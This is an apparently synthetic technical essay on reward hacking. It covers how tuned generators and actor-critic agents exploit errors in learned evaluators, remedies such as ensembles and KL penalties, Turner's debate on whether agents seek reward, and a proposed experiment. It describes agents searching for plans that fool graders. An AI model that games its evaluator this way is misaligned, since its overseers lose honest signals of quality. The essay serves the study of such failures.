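In the ripple example, the single step works only if its length suits the width of the error. At a = 1 the evaluator's slope is +2.8 when it should be −2. A step of 0.03 against this slope leads to a = 0.97, where the slope is −2.9, so the actor moves the right way. A step of 0.1 leads to a = 0.9, on the next ripple, where the slope is still positive at +0.8. An exact search within 0.1 would find the lowest score at a = 1.1, where the slope is −2.1.

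Using the lowest nearby score does not remove broad errors, even if the search for it is exact. If the score rises steadily in some direction, as in the linear account of adversarial examples, the lowest nearby score is lower by the same amount everywhere, so the slope does not change. Most of the damage people notice in tuned generators, such as colour casts and over-rich detail, looks more like a broad error than a narrow one.

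Kim and Sim's evidence begins with a measure of sharpness, the average drop from a picture's score to the lowest score nearby:

S = E[r(x) − min over ‖δ‖ < ρ of r(x + δ)]

For a smooth reward and a small ρ, sharpness is about ρ times the length of the action gradient. As Stable Diffusion 1.5 was tuned on HPSv2 with DRaFT, sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward.

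These numbers support the theory only weakly. PickScore and ImageReward are also learned from human choices and may share errors with HPSv2. In addition, any quantity that rises steadily during a training run, including the number of updates so far, will correlate negatively with any quantity that falls. Sharpness may have risen because the pictures were becoming less like the reward model's training data, while their quality fell for some other reason.

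Comparing tuning with and without the flattened reward is a better test because it changes only the slope. The table gives scores from ImageReward, which was not used to train the generators. The untuned generator scored −0.069.

| Tuning method | Ordinary reward | Picture changed | Weights changed | Both (RSA-FT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 0.126 | 0.182 | 0.157 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 0.032 | 0.453 | 0.511 | 0.528 |
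| ReFL | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.882 | 0.932 |
| DRTune | 0.842 | 0.878 | 0.853 | 0.903 |

RSA-FT also raised the HPS score in every row, so it did more than slow the climb. The gains are mostly modest, and the one large gain is for AlignProp, whose ordinary run had barely improved on the untuned generator. With DRTune, either change alone slightly lowered PickScore. Kim and Sim's main results table lists 1.452 for DRTune with RSA-FT, but their text and ablation both give 0.903. They also asked 17 people to compare pictures, but say the study is too small for firm conclusions.

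Flattening may not explain these gains. Kim and Sim chose ρ = 0.01. If that is the length of the change to a whole 512-by-512 picture, as the formula implies, each colour value typically changes by about 0.00001, hundreds of times less than one brightness level. The reward model's slope should be almost the same after such a small change, unless the model is extremely sharp.

### Combining several evaluators

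Networks that start from different random weights usually make somewhat different errors, so a designer can train several evaluators and combine their scores. The simplest rule takes their mean, m. A more cautious rule takes the minimum. Another subtracts a penalty for disagreement,

m − β · s

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and β sets the strength of the penalty. With two evaluators and β = 1, this is the minimum again, as in Nauman and Cygan's formula for TD3 and SAC.

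Taking the mean of several evaluators' scores also averages their slopes, so unrelated errors partly cancel. Suppose many evaluators have ripples of the same size in unrelated positions. At a = 1, the slope of one evaluator would point the wrong way 37% of the time, and the slope of the mean of ten would do so about 4% of the time. Taking the minimum score guards against overrated outputs, but it doesn't average the slopes, because the minimum has the slope of whichever evaluator gives the lowest score.

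The next table shows how the rules treat invented scores for three pictures, with β = 1.

| Picture | True quality | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 5.1, 4.9, 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Odd grain | 4 | 8.0, 4.0, 3.9 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Purple cast | 4 | 6.2, 6.0, 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

One evaluator scores the grainy picture far too high, which is enough to distort the mean, but the other two rules still rank that picture last. All three evaluators score the purple picture too high, and it ranks first under every rule.

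*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) generalises this by splitting each evaluator's error into a part common to all evaluators and a part specific to that evaluator. The specific parts cause disagreement and cancel when the scores are averaged. The common part remains after averaging and causes no disagreement. It is harmless if it raises the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, since their ranking stays the same, but an actor can exploit it if it favours some responses over others. An actor that follows the slope of a disagreement penalty therefore moves towards outputs on which the evaluators agree, whether or not the evaluators are right.

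For robots, *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (2021) introduced REDQ, which extends SAC to a larger group of critics. For each update it draws a random subset of M critics from a total of N and computes the target

y = r + γ[min over the subset of Q′(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]

All N critics then train towards the same y. Murphy explains that the group reduces variance and the minimum reduces overestimation, and that N = M = 2 gives something close to TD3's rule. A larger subset lowers the target. With independent errors of the size assumed earlier for TD3, the minimum of two critics is too low by 0.56 on average, the minimum of three by 0.85, and the minimum of ten by 1.54. *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (2025) describes REDQ's main theorem as showing that, with N fixed, enlarging the subset moves the bias from overestimation to underestimation.

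REDQ needs this control because it makes many updates for every step the robot takes, which reduces the experience it needs but increases overestimation. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that using ten critics with subsets of two reduced the bias but required a lot of computation. The ten critics also differ only in their random starting weights, and any error in the shared target reaches all of them.

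The benefit of combining reward models depends on how they came to differ. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that a language model tuned on one reward model may not improve according to another trained on the same data. Combining several reward models reduced this over-optimization, both in training and when choosing among finished answers. Reward models that were pretrained separately generalized better than ones that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, though both kinds of ensemble beat a single model. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because some errors appeared in every member and the language model exploited them. Adversarial examples carry over from one classifier to another in a similar way.

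*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports training a language model on the combined judgements of several evaluators. The reward curve was smoother than with one evaluator. But as with one evaluator, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising.

The need to save compute pushes designers towards groups whose members share more. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists lighter versions, such as one large network with several small output layers, or a single model made by averaging the weights of several. It cites a comparison in which separate LoRA corrections resisted reward hacking better than separate output layers. That fits Eisenstein and colleagues' result, since members that share most of their weights probably share most of their errors.

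### Keeping the actor close to the original

The remaining remedies leave the evaluator's errors in place and limit how far the actor can follow them. SAC's entropy bonus is closely related to the KL penalty on a tuned generator. When actions have a limited range, the bonus equals, up to a constant, a KL penalty towards a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. That policy is a reasonable default reference for torques, but for pictures it would favour static, so developers use the original generator instead.

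Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, build the penalty into the evaluator of each denoising step. Their objective is the reward of the finished picture minus α times the KL divergence from the original generator, added up over all steps. The value of arriving at a partly denoised image xₜ₋₁ is then a *soft Q-function*,

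Q(xₜ, xₜ₋₁) = α log E[exp(r(x₀)/α)]

where the average runs over the pictures the original generator might finish from there. It lies between the average reward and the highest one. If half of those pictures score 5 and half score 7, it is 6.05 with α = 10, 6.43 with α = 1 and 6.93 with α = 0.1.

With exact values, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each next image by exp(Q/α) and rescales. With α = 2, one extra point of Q makes an image 1.65 times as likely relative to the others. This keeps the policy from collapsing onto the top-scoring image, but it doesn't correct errors in the reward model. If the reward model gives purple pictures an undeserved point, they also become 1.65 times as likely relative to the others.

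Training a critic for this quantity is difficult, so Kang and colleagues replace it with the reward of the predicted finished picture. The loss for one step of their method, SQDF, is

−γᵗ⁻¹ · r(x̂₀(xₜ₋₁)) + α · KL(tuned step ‖ original step)

and the gradient passes through the prediction and a single denoising step, so no long chain of derivatives can explode. The replacement has a cost. The prediction approximates an average of the possible pictures, and the reward of an average picture is not the average reward, especially in the early steps, where the prediction is poor.

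Kang and colleagues add three things to make up for this. A *consistency model*, a network trained to jump from a noisy image to a clean one, makes the prediction more accurate. A replay buffer reuses earlier images. A discount γ of 0.9 reduces the reward's weight to about 0.6% at the first of 50 denoising steps, so training barely changes the layout. Sorokin and colleagues similarly preserved variety by leaving the early steps to the original generator. When Kang and colleagues removed the discount, the aesthetic score eventually rose higher, but variety and the match to the prompt dropped sharply.

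On the LAION aesthetic predictor, ReFL and DRaFT reached high scores, but prompt match and variety fell steeply. DDPO reached lower scores and also lost variety quickly. With HPSv2 as the reward, SQDF kept the best prompt match and variety of the four methods at equal reward. Kang and colleagues also added KL penalties of varying strength to DRaFT and DDPO, but SQDF still had the better trade-off between reward and variety at most settings.

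In another experiment, the methods could query the aesthetic predictor only a limited number of times. SQDF and SEIKO, an earlier KL-penalized backpropagation method, trained a stand-in reward model on the predictor's scores and followed the stand-in's slope. To encourage exploration, both added a bonus for uncertainty, computed either from several output heads (bootstrap) or from a formula (UCB). PPO trained directly on the predictor's scores. The table gives averages over three runs. Variety is the average difference between pictures as measured by DreamSim, a network that imitates human judgements of similarity.

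| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SEIKO, UCB | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.32 |
| SQDF, bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| SQDF, UCB | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.54 |

SQDF matched prompts much better than the bootstrap version of SEIKO at nearly the same aesthetic score, so the difference does not come from raising that score less. SEIKO also had a KL penalty, so the penalty alone cannot explain the difference. The discount, the shorter gradient and the consistency model probably account for much of it. PPO's prompt match fell at a lower aesthetic score, though its runs varied widely. Learned networks produced all these measures, and no people rated the pictures.

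These results are consistent with Liang and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty mainly delays hacking. A penalty on distance from the original is the same for a change that improves the picture and an equally large change that fools the reward model.

### Which error each remedy addresses

The last row of the table covers new rewards that robots collect and new human judgements of a generator's latest pictures. Of these remedies, only new data of this kind can reliably correct an error that every evaluator shares.

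| Remedy | Wrong slope | Wrong ranking of outputs | Effect on the climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the critic's slope (MAGE) | Corrects it, if the dynamics model's slopes are right | Only among nearby actions | May speed it up |
| Flatten the reward (RSA-FT) | Corrects narrow errors | No | No slowing in the tests |
| Mean of several evaluators | Reduces errors that differ between evaluators | Reduces errors that differ between evaluators | Little |
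| Minimum, or penalty on disagreement | Not directly | Rejects outputs that only some evaluators overrate | Slows it where evaluators disagree |
| Entropy bonus (SAC) | Averages out narrow errors | No | Limits how far the policy narrows |
| KL penalty alone | No | No | Only slows it |
| Soft Q-function with KL penalty (SQDF) | Avoids exploding gradients, not the evaluator's errors | No | Slows it, with more variety kept at equal reward |
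| New rewards or judgements for the latest outputs | Gradually, near those outputs | Yes, including shared errors | Depends on how fast data arrives |

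## Does a gradient through the critic make reward the policy's target?

A policy can pick up its evaluator's errors without aiming at a high score. Its target matters most in situations that training did not cover. Suppose a tidying robot finds a switch that gives it reward without any tidying. The robot will press the switch if its target is reward, but not if its target is a tidy room.

### Turner's claim and its scope

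Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not, in general, what a trained agent pursues. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Such an agent would rather get the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. The definition covers only the agent's choices, so a reward optimizer does not need an explicit representation of reward.

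Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Turner argues that the update strengthens the computations that produced the action, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. The button played no part in the decision, so the update does not strengthen any interest in the button. If the robot later works out what the button does, Turner expects it to have a reason not to press the button, because doing so would reinforce button-pressing and leave more rubbish on the floor.

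Turner's reply to the objection that training selects for policies that get high reward is that it selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim at it.

Turner concedes that some people value reward for its own sake, and that a robot which happened to press the button early in training would learn to press it more. In 2025 he added that he had overlooked the effect of pretraining on language models. A pretrained model can already have thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning begins, and training on human feedback may well strengthen them. He considers this an empirical question.

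A September 2023 note limits Turner's essay to model-free policy gradients such as PPO and REINFORCE. Both reinforce actions that the policy took, whereas a pathwise update moves the policy's output towards one it may never have produced. DDPG is model-free, so Turner's label covers it, but "strengthening the computations that led to reward" does not describe its updates well.

Turner had already revised his wording in November 2022 to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, which fits both gradients. He has also said in a comment that the essay's analysis covers only the model-free case, but that he believes the lesson applies more widely.

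### ActorCriticBot and PolicyGradientBot

Two commenters debated the wider case under the forum question *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* A sceptic of Turner's view answered yes, arguing that training gives an agent a value function that rates outcomes and machinery that searches for highly rated ones, so the agent will search for any outcome that the value function wrongly rates highly. A defender of Turner's view replied that an agent has no particular reason to look for such flaws in its value function.

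The participants in the discussion later named specific designs to make sure they were discussing the same systems. PolicyGradientBot is a single large network that learns from rewards by policy gradients. ActorCriticBot has a separate critic, and gradients flow from the critic into the actor.

The sceptic argued that these gradients carry much more information than rewards do. ActorCriticBot therefore needs fewer samples to learn, but some of what it learns is about the critic's weaknesses. Suppose the critic overrates blue diamonds. The gradient will be steeper for actions that obtain blue diamonds, and the actor will develop circuits related to blueness. A sufficiently intelligent actor that later finds a bucket of blue paint might paint its diamonds blue. The sceptic thought that PolicyGradientBot could go wrong too, but that training it was closer to shaping behaviour directly.

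The defender thought the source of the gradients made almost no difference. In this view, training on the critic's outputs does not make the actor optimize for them, because the actor does not choose by estimating the critic's score for each possible plan. It responds to features of its situation that came before positive feedback in training. For example, a critic might rate counterfeit money as highly as money earned by doing the task. But if the agent never counterfeited money in training, it never got feedback for doing so, and no gradient trained the actor to pursue the things that lead to counterfeit money.

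Unlike the other bot, ActorCriticBot has a learned critic and differentiates through it. A language model trained with PPO on a reward model has a learned evaluator but gets no gradient through it. The derivation for noisy policies suggests that having a learned evaluator matters more than differentiating through it. With the same noisy policy and the same smooth critic, the score-function and pathwise gradients have the same average, so both would teach the actor to favour blue. The pathwise gradient would usually do so from fewer samples.

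### Gradients from situations the actor never reached

The defender's argument relies on the actor getting no gradient from states it never reached. Whether that is true depends on where the training states come from.

In DDPG, the states used in updates come from the robot's experience, so no update starts from a state the robot has never been in. But the critic's slope at each state depends on its estimates for actions the robot may not have taken there, and those estimates include the return it predicts from the unseen states that would follow. Suppose a delivery robot has driven at up to 1 metre per second and earned more reward the faster it went. The critic's slope at top speed will probably be positive, so the update makes the robot drive faster still, towards states it has never reached, such as a crash.

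The defender's argument is stronger for counterfeiting. A robot can reach a higher speed through many small increases, each with a gradient to follow, but there may be no such path from printing menus to printing banknotes. Once the robot reaches a new state, experience also helps correct errors in the critic, but not errors in the reward. If the reward function counts forged notes as money, a successful forgery confirms the critic's high estimate.

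An agent trained in imagination can receive gradients from states that no real agent has reached. If its world model predicts that some actions lead to forged money, and the critic rates the result highly, the actor learns to favour those actions before anyone has tried them. This applies to both DreamerV3's score-function gradient and the first Dreamer's pathwise gradient, because both use states generated by the model. The first Dreamer's imagined trajectories are short, which limits how far they can depart from recorded states. The stochastic value gradient methods that evaluate the model's derivatives only at recorded states are closer to DDPG in this respect.

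With a frozen reward model, the actor has produced every output that receives a score, so the defender's claim is literally true. But this offers little protection, because no one checks whether the score is right. Each update changes the outputs slightly, and the next gradient is computed at the changed outputs. Stanford lecture slides similarly warn that a reward model trained on natural language might fail to give low scores to unnatural text.

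In the forum discussion, the sceptic warned that training the actor after the value network had stopped learning would wreck the agent. The defender expected the value network to keep learning along with the policy, even during deployment. Image generators are usually tuned against a fixed reward model, and neither of them was defending that setup.

### What remains after the critic is corrected

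The sceptic also argued that correcting the critic might not fully correct the actor. Suppose the actor finds a flaw in the critic about every 100 training steps, and human labels take 50 steps to fix it. During those 50 steps, exploiting the flaw strengthens a "try weird hacks" circuit in the actor. The fix stops this reinforcement, but the sceptic saw no negative feedback to weaken the circuit, because the labels train only the critic. The actor finds a new flaw 50 steps later, and the cycle might preserve the circuit indefinitely.

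The defender replied that the circuits for making real diamonds gain strength throughout, so the hacking circuit keeps losing influence by comparison.

DDPG's updates follow the critic's slope at the actor's current action, which gives the defender a further argument in the case of a single trick. If the actor still uses the trick after the critic has corrected its estimate of the trick's value, the new slope moves the actor away from it. A general tendency to try strange things would be harder to remove, since each correction concerns one trick. But it's unclear whether a network that turns joint angles into torques could have such a tendency. The sceptic's step counts are illustrative rather than measured.

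### Learning the critic's biases without seeking its score

The sceptic thought the actor would very likely contain many components that in effect predict how the critic will score a situation. The blue-diamond example supports a weaker claim, that the actor would contain components that respond to blueness. Those components would lead it to paint diamonds blue even if someone deleted the critic. If a new critic scored blue diamonds 0 and grey stones 10, an actor that responded only to blueness would still take the diamonds.

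A pathwise update also indicates which nearby outputs score higher, but contains no information about how high the actor's own output scored. Subtracting a baseline removes much the same information from score-function updates.

The critic's score is only an estimate of future reward. The critic usually learns by reducing its temporal-difference error, and *Decision-Aware Actor-Critic with Function Approximation & Theoretical Guarantees* (Vaswani, Kazemi and colleagues, 2023) describes this objective as potentially decorrelated with the goal of high reward. An actor that came to pursue the quantity it is trained to increase would therefore pursue the critic's estimate, which can be high when the reward is low. The actor-critic version of a generative adversarial network is an extreme case, since its actor cannot affect the reward at all.

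Some designs do give the actor information about expected reward. Actors and critics often share layers, and one commenter on Turner's claim argued that for most practical purposes this gives the actor all the information about reward that it needs. Dreamer's actor takes as input the latent state that the model uses to predict reward. But a person can know what a job pays and choose it for other reasons, and an actor can likewise have information about reward without aiming at it.

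The sceptic's better argument for score-seeking was that a perfectly trained actor would always choose the action the critic rates highest. In the situations covered by training, an actor that had learned a good action for each state would then behave exactly like one that worked out what the critic would score highly, so we could not tell them apart by their training performance.

Training on many tasks might favour an actor that works out how it is scored. Turner points out that if one agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, both tasks could strengthen its thoughts about reward, while only mazes would reinforce its maze-solving skills. This applies whichever gradient trains the agent. Language models have very broad training and know enough to reason about how people score them, but they learn mostly from scored samples of their output. Most actors trained by gradients through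 an evaluator control robots or generate images, and they probably have much less capacity for such reasoning.

### Graders used in training and graders used in decisions

Turner makes a related argument against designing agents whose only aim is to find plans that a *grader* rates highly. Even if the grader is supposed to measure how many diamonds a plan will produce, Turner says the agent aims for high ratings and not for diamonds, so it will search for plans that fool the grader.

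He compares two imaginary children, one who wants to work hard and behave well, and another who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. Both behave well at first. Then the second child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the teacher. As the child becomes more intelligent, he finds larger errors in her judgement, and eventually his behaviour has nothing to do with hard work.

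The problem gets worse as the agent considers more plans. If all plans are equally good and the grader's errors follow a normal distribution, the grader overrates the top-rated plan by an average of about 1.5 standard deviations with ten plans, 3.2 with a thousand and 4.9 with a million. Turner is about 95% confident that no one will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

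His argument concerns agents that use ratings to decide what to do. He does not object to using a grader in training to make an agent care about diamonds. One reply to a critic of the essay distinguishes how the finished agent thinks from how its designers get it to think that way. Its example is a simulated body that people train to do backflips by rating its attempts. The resulting policy can do a backflip without tracking or predicting the ratings.

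The critic answered that the problem then returns in training. Suppose designers have taught an agent to value diamonds, and it finds a cheaper manufacturing process that leaves some impurities. It has to decide how impure a diamond can be, and its search for efficiency tends to exploit any flaw in its concept of a diamond. The designers therefore have to make that concept accurate, much as they would a grader. In the critic's view, people and AI have partly conflicting aims in either design. A grader also has the advantage that changing it can change the agent's behaviour after training.

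Nearly all the actors described so far use their evaluators only in training. A robot controller trained with DDPG can run without its critic, and a tuned image generator can generate images without its reward model. But planners that search through a world model use an evaluator to choose plans, and in Tian and colleagues' experiments they found plans that the evaluator scored too highly. ∇-Reasoner also uses its evaluator when answering, by adjusting a language model's draft along a reward model's gradient.

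Turner's warning also applies to training runs, though he did not intend it for them. Backpropagation through a frozen reward model is a search for outputs with high ratings, and it can find the model's errors. But the training algorithm does this search, which ends when training ends, and the finished generator need not aim for high ratings.

### The dispute over Dreamer

Another forum post pointed out that reinforcement learning researchers themselves try to maximize reward, since they keep the algorithms that produce high-scoring policies. It predicted that in a maze where the agent has to find cheese, a policy trained with Dreamer would look more like a reward maximizer than policies from earlier maze experiments, because Dreamer's developers had worked hard to build an algorithm that maximizes reward, while the earlier researchers only needed policies good enough to study.

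Turner agreed that the researchers' own selection was worth pointing out, but thought it was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward. He said he might accept a bet on the prediction.

The prediction is about how well an algorithm maximizes reward, so it does not depend on whether the algorithm uses pathwise gradients. A policy that finds the cheese more reliably would fit either view, because it might have learned to seek the cheese, which was the task, or to seek the reward for finding it. Testing the prediction would require a maze in which the cheese and the reward are in different places.

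Turner suspects that whether an agent optimizes reward depends mainly on how much of its computation is search at the time of acting. He expects AIXI to optimize reward, since it is a theoretical agent that considers every possible plan and picks the one with the most expected reward. He does not expect this of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines search with a learned value network. A commenter made a similar point about MuZero, a related program that also learns a model of its environment. If MuZero's search has a target, the target is plans that its value function rates highly, which may not be the plans that earn the most reward.

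By this standard, Dreamer is closer to DDPG than to AIXI, because its trained actor picks each action from the current latent state without searching.

### An experiment that could separate the two

A useful test would give a trained actor choices in which the task, the critic's favourite feature and the critic's score point to different options. Suppose an actor has learned to collect diamonds with a critic that overrates blue ones. The experimenters then freeze the actor and change the critic so that it gives high scores only to grey stones. They offer the actor three objects:

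| Object | Completes the task | Has the favoured colour | Scores highly after the change | An actor that picks it seems to aim at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White diamond | Yes | No | No | The task |
| Blue glass | No | Yes | No | A feature that the old critic overrated |
| Grey stone | No | No | Yes | The score |

The actor needs some way to find out that the scores have changed. If the experimenters changed the critic in secret, a DDPG actor would behave exactly as before, whatever its target was. Continuing training would not help, because the new critic's gradient would train any actor to prefer grey stones. One solution is to show the critic's score for each nearby object on a screen, both in training and in the test. The scores would have to vary enough during training for the screen to be informative.

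An actor that chose the grey stone might only have learned to pursue high numbers on screens. It would still be a reward optimizer under Turner's definition if it reliably chose the score over the task. To check for this, the experimenters could tell the actor that the screen is broken and give it the real scores in writing. The actor would need to understand language and have either practice with written scores or enough general knowledge to use them.

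To isolate the effect of the gradient, the experimenters could train one group of actors with pathwise gradients and another with score-function gradients. Both groups would need the same critic, starting weights and noise, and training would stop when they reached the same score. If the pathwise group chose the grey stone more often over many runs, that would be evidence that differentiating the critic encourages score-seeking. A large difference would be surprising, since the two gradients agree on average under these conditions. It seems more likely that both groups would prefer blue glass.

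A planner that consults the critic before each choice would make a good control. It should switch to the grey stone as soon as the critic changes, which would confirm that the test can detect score-seeking. *Human preferences as RL critic values* proposes that developers could change an AI system's goals and behaviour by directly editing its critic. Such an edit should affect the planner at once, and the test would show whether it has any effect on an already trained actor before retraining.
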